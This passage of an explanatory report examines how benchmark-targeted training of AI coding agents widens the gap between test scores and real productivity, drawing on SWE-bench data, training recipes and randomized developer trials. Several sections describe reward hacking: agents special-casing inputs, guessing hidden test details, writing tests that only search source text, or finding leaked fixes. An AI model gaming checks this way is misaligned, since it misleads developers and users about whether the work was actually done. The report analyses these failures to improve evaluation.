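# Benchmark-targeted training and the gap between AI agents' benchmark scores and their performance in real work

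## What agent benchmarks and field studies measure

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a web browser. Companies that release a new model usually publish its scores on a few public tests, and these headline benchmarks strongly influence which model people regard as the best. The richest evidence comes from software, where the main tests are SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Scores have climbed quickly. When *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original set of tasks, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them without an agent's tools. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up selection of those tasks.

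Developers also choose training tasks, data or model versions to raise particular benchmark scores. This raises two questions: whether agents with higher scores get more real work done, and whether the choice of benchmark shapes which skills improve, so that agents become very strong at what the tests cover but stay weak at other jobs that people find no harder.

### One SWE-bench task

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task from Sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user found that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The user filed an issue (a bug report) on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, with the error message and three lines that reproduced the crash. A developer later fixed the bug in a pull request (a proposed code change), which the project merged. The pull request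 also added a test to check that `kernS` turns that text into the right formula.

To make an exam question out of it, the benchmark's builders wind the repository back to the moment before the fix. They hand the agent the old code and the text of the issue, and they keep the human repair (the reference patch) and the tests to themselves. The agent looks through the files, makes its edits and hands in a patch of its own, a list of lines to add and remove. Then the grader takes over. A grader is whatever decides if an attempt counts as solved, and here it is a program that applies the patch and runs two sets of tests:

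- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must now pass. The `kernS` test is one.
- Pass-to-pass tests worked before the fix and must go on working. They catch an agent that repairs one thing and breaks another.

The task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes, and there is no partial credit. The patch does not have to resemble the human one.

To build the original SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix and discarded every case in which no test went from fail to pass, which left 2,294 tasks. The filter is sensible, but it excludes work that nobody wrote up as an issue or that no automatic test can check. The average codebase in the set has 438,000 lines, while the average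 reference patch touches 33 of them in one or two files, so a good part of each task is finding the right place to make the change.

It also let through many flawed tasks. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test passed only if the new code issued a deprecation warning in the exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not see. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and discarded a task if any one of the three raised a serious objection. The reviewers found that the description was too vague in 38.3% of the tasks and that the tests might unfairly reject valid solutions in 61.1%. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks. From the rest it assembled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, taking as many of the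 longer ones as it could and drawing the others at random. The best score of its model GPT-4o rose from 16% on the old set to 33.2% on the new one. Some of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, though scores also rose among tasks of equal difficulty.

The 500 tasks kept for SWE-bench Verified test a useful but narrow part of software engineering. According to Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and five of the 12 projects supply over 80%. About 87% are bug fixes. The reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. Brand and Denain concluded that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues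 in Python projects by themselves.

### From 500 results to one percentage

The score is the share of tasks resolved: 400 out of 500 makes 80%. A different set of 500 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different number, and statisticians call the typical size of that wobble the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. For a score *p* (as a fraction) on *n* pass-or-fail tasks,

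standard error = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* ).

For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 76.5% to 83.5%. If someone repeated the test many times with fresh tasks and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

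The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone, because both scores have sampling error. Suppose one model scores 80% and another 83%. If the two results are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so its confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to +8 points. That interval includes zero, so the models may well be equally good. Miller recommends comparing the models task by task, which narrows the interval when both tend to fail the same tasks.

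Related tasks, by contrast, increase the error. On reading tests with several questions about one passage, Miller found true errors up to three times as large as the simple formula gives. Tasks from one codebase may be related in a similar way, so scores on a test that draws nearly half its tasks from Django call for caution. Scores also vary by chance from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of several set-ups. The same agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though nothing changed between runs. An announced gain of two or three points from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

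The interval applies only to the imaginary pool of similar tasks, which come from public Python projects and have clear reports and existing tests. It doesn't measure how well an agent would perform on a company's private code in another language, which matters most to a buyer.

A score also depends on the harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, instructions and memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that an agent evaluation tests the harness and the model together. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected public Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.6 and found scores of 58.0% in one harness and 79.8% in another. When two companies each test their own model in their own harness, the difference between their scores can therefore come from the harnesses as well as the models.

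### SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method as SWE-bench but with larger problems. It contains 1,865 problems from 41 projects in several programming languages and leaves out trivial edits. The reference patches average 107 lines in four files. People rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements, plus the names of functions where the tests depend on them, so that a correct solution does not fail over a name. This is fairer to the agent, but as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, it also removes part of the real job, which is working out what the person who filed the request wants.

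They also split the problems to guard against contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's problems or solutions are in a model's training data. Anyone can download 731 of the problems. The researchers hold back another 858, taken from other public projects, to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the downloadable ones. The last 276 come from startups' private code. In September 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems and 15.7% of the private ones. The startups' code may be harder, or models may do worse on code that wasn't in their training data, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.0% in R&D World's table, although OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

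Terminal-Bench's tasks are written by hand rather than drawn from pull requests, and the agent works on them by typing commands in a terminal. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a task as a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computer environment), a test suite and a reference solution. One task is to build the Linux kernel from source; others involve training a model or configuring a system. Merrill and Shaw released version 2.0, which had 89 tasks, in November 2025 (*Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*).

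Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench cannot be read as a trend, because the tasks change between versions. In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1. Two months later, *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026) widened the range to fields such as finance, accounting and engineering. Its results page lists Claude Fable 5 at 33.8%, compared with 83.8% on version 2.1, because the newer tasks are harder. For version 4.0, the maintainers removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 56% on that version.

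### Field performance

Field performance is what an agent, or a person using one, achieves on real work. Researchers usually measure it in one of three ways.

The most direct measure is how long a developer takes to finish a task with and without the AI tool. Time per task doesn't measure quality, however, and an hour saved today may lead to two hours of rework next month.

The second measure is accepted work, most often the number of merged pull requests or the share of an agent's pull requests that people merge. It means a person has reviewed the result, which no benchmark test suite can replace. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) warn that "resolved" means only that a run passed the benchmark, which does not establish that a project's maintainers would accept it. Gorinova and colleagues cite a collection of 456,000 pull requests written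 by agents, of which people accepted between 35% and 64%, while headline scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the tasks differ and maintainers reject pull requests for many reasons, including that they never wanted the change.

The third measure is finished products, such as released versions, new apps, and features delivered to customers. These come closest to what people want from software, but they arrive late, and many other things affect them. The three measures can also diverge. A programmer may write code twice as fast but still wait just as long for a colleague to review it, so the number of releases barely changes.

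Whichever measure researchers choose, they want to estimate uplift, the change in speed or output caused by access to the tool. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can't isolate uplift, because keen or skilled programmers may adopt new tools sooner. A randomized trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing which people get the tool, or which tasks they may use it for, so that skill and difficulty are equal on average between the two groups. Researchers can then attribute any difference too large to be explained by chance to the tool. The usual weakness of these trials is their small size. If a small trial finds a time saving of 20% with a 95% confidence interval from −5% to 45%, the tool may save a lot of time or slightly slow people down.

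Researchers often can't assign an agent to teams at random because the company has already given it to some of them. They then use a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose one team gets an agent and goes from 10 merged pull requests a week to 16, while a second team without the agent goes from 10 to 13 over the same period. A before-and-after comparison of the first team would put the agent's effect at six pull requests a week. But the second team gained three without an agent, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 6 − 3 = 3. This assumes that both teams' output would have changed by the same amount if neither had received the agent. If the company gave it first to a team whose output was already rising faster, the estimate is too high.

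### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it to control the economy. People now cite Goodhart's law more broadly to mean that a measure becomes less reliable when it becomes a target. When nobody aims at a coding test's score, the agent that resolves the most issues is probably also good at related work, because both require the same skills. Once developers train for the score, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which a grader's verdicts strengthen whatever the agent did to pass, the score may rise because the agent has become a better programmer. It may also rise because the agent has become familiar with Django or learned what hidden tests tend to check, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these causes. Goodhart's law is not quantitative,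 and a test that developers aim at can lose a little of its value or nearly all of it, depending on what they train on and how much of the resulting skill carries over to other work.

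## 2024–2025: training on tasks built like the benchmark

A developer can aim at a coding benchmark without training on any of its tasks. There are four main routes:

- The developer builds training tasks by the benchmark's own recipe, using other software projects.
- It buys private training environments of the same shape. A training environment consists of a task, a place for the agent to act and a grader.
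- It scores many data mixes or model versions on the benchmark and keeps the best one.
- It leaves the model alone and tunes the harness.

The leading companies publish little about their training, so the clearest view of it comes from four open projects from 2024 and 2025. The best of the four models solved 42.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each, less than half the share Claude Fable 5 solved in 2026. But developers still use these projects' methods, on a much larger scale.

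### Three recipes for training tasks

SWE-bench came with about 19,000 training examples, but these contained only the human patches, with no working copy of the software in which an agent could run tests. In December 2024, Pan, Wang and colleagues filled that gap in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They ran SWE-bench's own extraction script on 358 other Python projects and got 64,689 candidate tasks. Getting an old version of a program to install and run is slow, so they did this for only 11 projects, which took about 200 hours of human work. They then used SWE-bench's validation script to keep only the tasks where the human fix passed more tests than the old code, which left 2,438.

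Pan and colleagues had two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempt the tasks. They kept 491 attempts that passed the tests and trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a freely downloadable model with 32 billion parameters, to reproduce them step by step. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Before training, the model got stuck repeating the same action in 29.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and after training it did so less often. Part of the gain therefore came from learning how to keep working with tools, which any agent needs.

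Four months later, *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a human bug report. The researchers started from commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, which far outnumber pull requests with a matching issue. Where a commit had no suitable test, they generated one that failed on the old code and passed on the new. A language model then wrote the missing bug report. They gave it the failing test as well as the code change, because reports based on the change alone were vague. This produced 8,135 tasks, or 4,578 after they dropped every project that also appears in SWE-bench. Training the same 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 3,321 successful attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score from 7.0% to 34.4%. In a smaller comparison, with 400 attempts of each kind, the model did about as well when trained with artificial reports as with real ones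 (27.8% against 28.0%).

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, turned the recipe around. Instead of looking for old bugs and rebuilding the software around them, they took software that already worked and broke it:

1. An agent installs the current version of a project and runs its tests, and a person checks the result.
2. A language model or a simple program plants bugs. The model may rewrite a function badly or undo an old pull request, while the program may delete a loop or swap an operator. Several small bugs can also be combined into a harder one.
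3. The test suite runs again, and a bug survives only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. About half of the candidates survive.
4. A language model writes a bug report in the style of a GitHub issue.

This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects, for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, and 36% of the attempts succeeded. Yang and colleagues kept 5,016 successes, with at most three per task because repeated successes on easy tasks made the trained model worse. After training on these, the same Qwen model reached 40.2%, a gain of 33.4 points.

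The scores of 20.6%, 34.4% and 40.2% are not a reliable ranking of the recipes, because the number of examples grew tenfold along the way and the teacher improved. When Yang and colleagues trained on only 500 successes from the older teachers, their model scored 28.2%, barely above what Jain and colleagues had reported at that size.

Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model on each type of bug separately. Undone pull requests, which most resemble SWE-bench tasks, gave the best score, 9.2%, and they attributed this to the resemblance. But rewritten functions gave 8.8% and mechanical edits 8.6%, and each figure has a margin of error of almost two points, so the lead may be chance. Only the bugs that a model had planted on request gave a clearly lower score, 5.7%. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) later compared one model trained on SWE-Gym's real tasks with the same model trained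 on SWE-smith's far more numerous planted ones, and the real tasks gave slightly better results.

All three teams kept SWE-bench's 12 projects out of their training tasks, so the gains did not come from practicing on the benchmark's own tasks. But like the benchmark's tasks, each training task has a Python project, a written bug report and tests that decide the result. In 2026, researchers tested whether the gains carry over to work of another form.

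### Imitation and reinforcement learning

In all three projects, the model learned mainly by imitating a stronger one. The stronger model attempts the tasks, tests filter out its failed attempts, and the student model learns to predict each thought and action in the successful ones. This method is stable and takes little compute, but it requires access to a stronger model. Pan and colleagues also tried training their 32-billion-parameter model on its own successes, but this did not help in their general-purpose harness.

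Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, because the model learns from the grader's scores on its own attempts. *DeepSWE* (July 2025), a joint project of Together AI and a team called Agentica, used only reinforcement learning. It started with Qwen3-32B, a newer model of the same size, and trained it on about 4,500 of the R2E-Gym tasks. In each training step, the model made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, in 512 separate containers. An attempt earned 1 if its patch passed a selection of both kinds of test within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Training ran for 200 steps over six days on 64 graphics processors.

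The update rule belongs to a family called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to an earlier paper on mathematical reasoning, DeepSeekMath. The idea is to judge each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. In the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives, the advantage *A* of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*,

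where *R*ᵢ is its reward, *μ* the mean reward of the group and *σ* the standard deviation within the group. Suppose that two of eight attempts pass:

- The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
- The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
- Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73.
- Each failing attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

The training then makes each token (a word or piece of a word) in the two passing attempts somewhat more likely, and each token in the six failing ones somewhat less likely, with a limit on how far one update can change the model. All tokens in an attempt get the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour on the way to a correct fix as much as the fix itself.

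If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Task difficulty therefore matters. A task that the model solves 2% of the time has a 15% chance of producing at least one success in eight attempts, but a 73% chance in 64. The formula gives more weight to rare successes. A single pass in eight attempts has an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each pass when half the attempts pass.

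Together AI considered that weighting a flaw and dropped the division by *σ*. It also compared each attempt with the average of the other seven, so in the example above a pass would count for 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and a failure for 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. Attempts that ran out of time or steps didn't count, even if their code passed. Otherwise, training might have reinforced attempts in which the model fixed the bug early and then edited random files.

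The reported score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%, averaged over 16 runs. Bjarnason and colleagues later ran both models in the same harness and got 23.9% for the original and 34.4% for the trained one. The starting scores are close, but the gain is about half as large. Different settings may explain this. For example, if attempts are limited in length, an agent that tends to run long can fail many tasks. The training clearly worked, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

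The choice of tasks mattered too. Together AI also tried reinforcement learning on SWE-Gym and SWE-smith but made little progress, often because every attempt at a task failed. Four models that had first been trained to imitate Claude's attempts didn't improve either, even after 100 rounds of reinforcement learning.

### What a pass-or-fail reward leaves out

Suppose that in one of the example's two passing attempts, the agent found the cause of the bug and fixed it with a clear three-line change. In the other, it copied 60 lines from elsewhere and added a special case for the input in the bug report. Because both pass the tests, both have an advantage of +1.73, and training reinforces them equally.

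If the bug report is ambiguous, one of the other six attempts may end with a sensible question to the user. Nobody is there to answer it, so the code stays unchanged and the tests fail. That attempt gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as one that broke the program, while an attempt that correctly guessed what the user meant would get +1.73.

Niederman, Yang and Erdil of the environment builder Mechanize give examples from daily use in their 2026 discussion, *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*. In one, an agent builds a pop-up window with a text box. If a user selects the text by dragging the mouse and lets go just outside the window, the window closes and the text is lost. A typical test misses this because it only opens the window, enters text and clicks "save". They also say agents often run a ten-minute command, display only the last ten lines of its output, find that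 the answer isn't there, and run the whole command again. During training, text uses up the limited space in which a model works, but waiting isn't penalized.

They also make a more serious charge about tasks scraped from the internet. Many of these, like the original SWE-bench, have hidden tests that require an unstated detail, such as the internal name of a text field, which the agent can only guess. They argue that training on thousands of such tasks produces models that are good at anticipating tests and careless about everything else. Mechanize sells carefully built environments, so it has an interest in saying that cheap ones do harm, and it bases the claim on experience rather than an experiment. But the mechanism follows from the formula, which gives a lucky guess an advantage of +2.65 if one attempt in eight finds the right name.

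Training on tests can also reward good habits. Together AI noticed that its agent had begun, without being asked, to try unusual inputs and look for existing tests that its change might break. A patch that breaks an existing test gets a reward of 0. These are selected anecdotes, but they fit the general pattern that agents trained with this kind of reward learn whatever helps them pass, including some habits that users want.

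A better grader could probably cover some of the rest. Asking questions is harder to grade, because the right amount depends on the user. Niederman and colleagues point out that some users are happy for an agent to push code straight to the main version of a project without permission, while others are furious when it does. Training on one group's complaints would make the agent worse for the other.

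### Inside the laboratories

The large developers adopted the same method. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 24,667 coding tasks that the Chinese company DeepSeek drew from pairs of issues and pull requests. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks made from mined pull requests and from planted bugs. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also from Alibaba, started with 33.3 million pull requests and produced 807,693 tasks in many programming languages. An Alibaba model trained with these tasks scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified. Costs vary widely. *Change2Task* (2026) cites another collection, with 45,320 environments, that cost about $891,000 to build.

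At that scale agents have to build the graders, and they also take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues had an agent write a test script for each task, which had to fail on the buggy code and pass on the fixed code. Some scripts did this by searching the source file for the expected lines without running the program, so the researchers added a second check that rejects such scripts. When Claude Opus 4.5 did this job, its scripts distinguished the two versions for 85.0% of pull requests, but only 77.8% also passed the second check.

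Developers also buy environments, though the public evidence about these purchases is mostly hearsay. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI around the start of 2026, collected answers from 18 people at environment startups, newer AI companies and frontier laboratories. One of their basic examples of an environment is a code repository with a bug to fix and tests to pass, much like the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also note that the company Prime Intellect offers bounties for environments, some based directly on prominent benchmarks.

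According to the interviewees, the laboratories most want the builders to guard against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model may look up the solution online, or find the later commit that contains the fix if the builder forgot to remove it. One interviewee's standard was that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." Meeting that standard takes many rounds of testing.

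Several interviewees also cared about difficulty. They wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, since a task that nobody has ever solved may be impossible. They also wanted a smooth range from easy to hard, so that tasks the model can't solve today come within reach as it improves. A laboratory might retire a task once the model's pass rate reaches around 70%. One researcher added that tasks should draw on common skills rather than be unrelated puzzles. The builders said their main problem was producing more tasks without lowering their quality.

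Demand was already moving away from the plain SWE-bench format. One founder described coding environments that add workplace tools such as GitHub, a task tracker and a code editor. Others expected rapid growth in environments for office tasks, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. But one interviewee, a researcher, saw an old problem persisting, because solutions that pass the same unit tests can differ in how well they are engineered.

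Most prices ran from $200 to $2,000 per task, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies in the business. They put the price of a website copy, on which agents practice clicking and typing, at about $20,000. They believe that buyers are acquiring failed startups for their private code, which can be turned into new tasks. They also suspect that the leading laboratories combine mined pull requests with planted bugs, as the open projects did, but the laboratories have not confirmed this.

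These sums are reasonable compared with the cost of computing. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that a company could reasonably spend about as much on an environment as on the computing needed to train on it. Redwood Research guessed that this computing costs $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, while Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's higher estimate of about $2,400 per task. Training on a cheap, faulty task therefore wastes far more than the task's purchase price. Redwood Research expected better environments to keep AI progress on its existing trend rather than speed it up, and expected skills that are easy to verify to improve faster than usefulness in real work.

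By September 2026, some training tasks came from real work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes environments built from coding sessions of the company's employees and outside partners, favoring very complex tasks and those the model had handled badly. This brings the tasks closer to what users need, but the evaluation points are still either fail-to-pass or pass-to-pass.

### Choosing the version with the best score

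A benchmark can influence a model even if nobody trains the model on similar tasks. Niederman and colleagues explain that an evaluation and a training environment have the same three parts: an instruction, a place to act and a grader. In training, an algorithm uses the grader's score to change the model's weights, whereas in an evaluation, researchers use it to decide which training method, settings or data to keep.

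Laboratories buy tasks differently for training and for evaluation. Reinforcement learning needs a huge variety of tasks and uses each one only a few times. DeepSWE's 200 steps of 64 tasks, for instance, come to fewer than three uses per task. Laboratories therefore buy training tasks in bulk and accept some faults. An evaluation needs far fewer tasks, but researchers run it repeatedly and base decisions on the results, so each task deserves more care and money. According to Ege Erdil, Mechanize's chief technology officer, a laboratory has hundreds of internal versions for every model it releases and needs to score them on both public and private benchmarks.

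Picking the highest score favors versions that really are better. It also favors lucky ones. Imagine ten versions that are equally good, so that their scores differ only by chance. In the repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard deviation lay between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If the noise is independent and roughly follows a bell curve, the highest of ten scores lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. That gives

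1.54 × 1.5 = 2.3 points at the median, and 1.54 × 1.8 = 2.8 points at the top of the range.

So a developer who tests ten equally good versions once each and reports the best score will typically show a false gain of two to three points. With a hundred versions, the false gain is nearly four points.

In practice, several things can shrink this effect. If all ten versions share half of the variance in their scores, for example because of server problems on the day they all ran, the illusory gain falls from 2.3 points to 1.6. Some agents' scores also vary less. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports a standard deviation of only 0.49 points across six runs of GPT-4 on an easier set of 300 SWE-bench tasks, for which the best of ten would gain about 0.8. Most importantly, a developer can repeat the test. Averaging 25 runs per version cuts the noise to a fifth and the illusory gain to under half a point. Erdil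 suggests that laboratories often run each task dozens of times for this reason, since neighboring versions differ so little.

Rerunning the benchmark can't reveal that a version is truly better at these 500 tasks but not at programming in general. More runs only make the developer more confident in the choice. Stephen Yang, an engineer at Mechanize, makes a similar point about graders: random errors average out over many tasks, but a grader that consistently favors the wrong behavior does as much damage with 5,000 tasks as with 50. To check that the chosen version is better in general, the developer has to test it on different tasks, preferably of a different kind. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company did so, or how much a public benchmark influenced its choice.

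### Tuning the harness

In the last route, the developer leaves the model unchanged, adjusts the instructions, tools or number of permitted steps, runs the benchmark, and keeps the changes that raise the score. The gains can be large. Scores that Yang and colleagues collected for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified range from 33.6% in one harness to 53.0% in another. Bjarnason and colleagues measured Devstral-2, an open coding model from the French company Mistral, at 63.5% in a minimal harness and 34.9% in the one Jain and colleagues built. A model can also perform better in the harness it was trained in, although the effect seems small for DeepSWE, which scored 34.4% in its own harness and 31.4% in an unfamiliar one.

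A harness can also make many attempts and submit only the most promising. Jain and colleagues had their trained model try each benchmark task 26 times, then ranked the patches with two helper models. One wrote and ran new tests, and the other read the record of each attempt and judged whether it looked right. A single attempt scored 34.4%. Ranking with either helper alone raised the score to about 43%, and using both raised it to 51%. Choosing among 16 attempts in the same way raised DeepSWE's score from 42.2% to 59%. The whole system really can perform at these levels, but only if the user pays for all the attempts.

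Small choices in a harness can also favor the benchmark. Jain and colleagues always showed their test-writing helper one sample test file so that it would use the right format. The sample came from Django, the benchmark's largest source of tasks. It contained no answers, but it would be less useful to a developer working on another codebase.

The usual safeguard is to tune on some tasks and report the score on others. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve agents, does this throughout. In its Terminal-Bench exercise, the agent under test may use 10 tasks while it adjusts a harness, and the score comes from 40 others. This split exposes a harness that works only on the tasks it was tuned on, but because all 50 tasks come from the same benchmark, it can't detect one that has become good at Terminal-Bench in general and at little else.

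## 2025–2026: randomized trials of developers with and without AI

Benchmark scores come from agents working alone, so they leave out the time a developer spends deciding what to hand over, waiting for the result, checking it and often repairing it. Randomized trials include that time, but they take months to run and publish, so their results always describe somewhat older tools.

### Company trials of an early assistant

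The largest trials date from 2022 and 2023, before coding agents were in common use. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025; published in *Management Science* in 2026), Cui, Demirer and colleagues analyzed three experiments that companies had run to decide whether to adopt GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed. Each company gave a randomly chosen group of its developers access first and the rest later. The researchers counted how many pull requests each developer completed per week.

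| Company | Trial | Developers | Change in pull requests | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| An unnamed electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | +54.0% | 42.6 |

The pooled estimate is a gain of 26.1%, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Each company's estimate is weighted by the inverse of its squared standard error, so Microsoft accounts for about 64% of the weight and the manufacturer, which had the most developers, for only 6%. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after a layoff that hit 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was −39%, with a standard error of 37 points, and including it lowers the pooled gain to 21%.

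The standard errors are large partly because many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails in February 2023. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on the people who took up Copilot because of the offer. In the first 29 weeks, Microsoft's developers with access completed 3.9% more pull requests than those without. If the offer had no effect on the people who ignored it, the whole difference came from the users. The published figures imply that users made up about 18% of the group on average over those weeks, which gives an estimated gain of about 22% per user (3.9 / 0.18). Dividing by 0.18 also raises the standard error, from 3.8 points to 22. The 27.4% in the table comes from a more precise version of this calculation, which gives more weight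 to the weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot.

Newer employees seemed to gain the most. At Microsoft, developers with less than the median time at the company completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, while longer-serving developers completed 13% more. In *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, Demirer told Walsh that the researchers saw little effect among experienced developers. That is plausible, but a difference this large between the two groups could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.21). The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the pull requests, but at Accenture the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%.

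### METR's trial of early 2025

Counting pull requests has a weakness. A developer with an assistant may split the same work into more pieces, and the count rises although nothing more gets done. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoided this by fixing the tasks before deciding who could use AI on them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in their own open-source projects. Each task went through the same steps:

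1. The developer picked a real bug report, feature request or other job from the project. If it was likely to take more than two hours, the developer split it up.
2. The developer forecast how long the task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted a pull request to the project's normal reviewers.
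5. After making any changes the reviewers wanted, the developer reported the total time.

The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had contributed 1,500 commits each. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When they were allowed to use AI, they could choose not to, and those who used it mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

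The work in the trial closely resembled SWE-bench tasks, which also come from issues and pull requests in mature open-source projects. But a human reviewer took the place of SWE-bench's hidden tests, and the agent had to save time for a developer who already knew the code.

Task lengths vary a lot, so comparing simple averages would have been noisy. Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty and fitted the equation

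log *T* = *α* + *β* · AI + *δ* · log *F* + *ε*.

Here *T* is the actual time, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *ε* is the variation that AI and *F* don't explain. The coefficient *β* measures the effect of AI. Because the equation uses logarithms, the percentage change in time is *e*^*β* − 1, so a *β* of 0.174, for example, means 19% more time. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but adjusting for the forecast made a real difference because the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the others.

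After the adjustment, tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Before the coin flips, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with an average predicted saving of 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine-learning specialists.

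The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take still correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They overestimated how much time AI would save overall, but they could tell which tasks it would help with more. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the less time they expected it to save, the more it slowed them down.

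### Why a capable tool can cost time

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other ten. Comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence with only 246 tasks, and Becker and colleagues warned readers not to rely on any single comparison.

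The other explanations for the slowdown depend on the developers' overconfidence in the AI. The developers could always ignore it, so if they had judged it correctly, they would have used it only when it saved time, and access could not have slowed them much. They kept using it because they thought it was helping.

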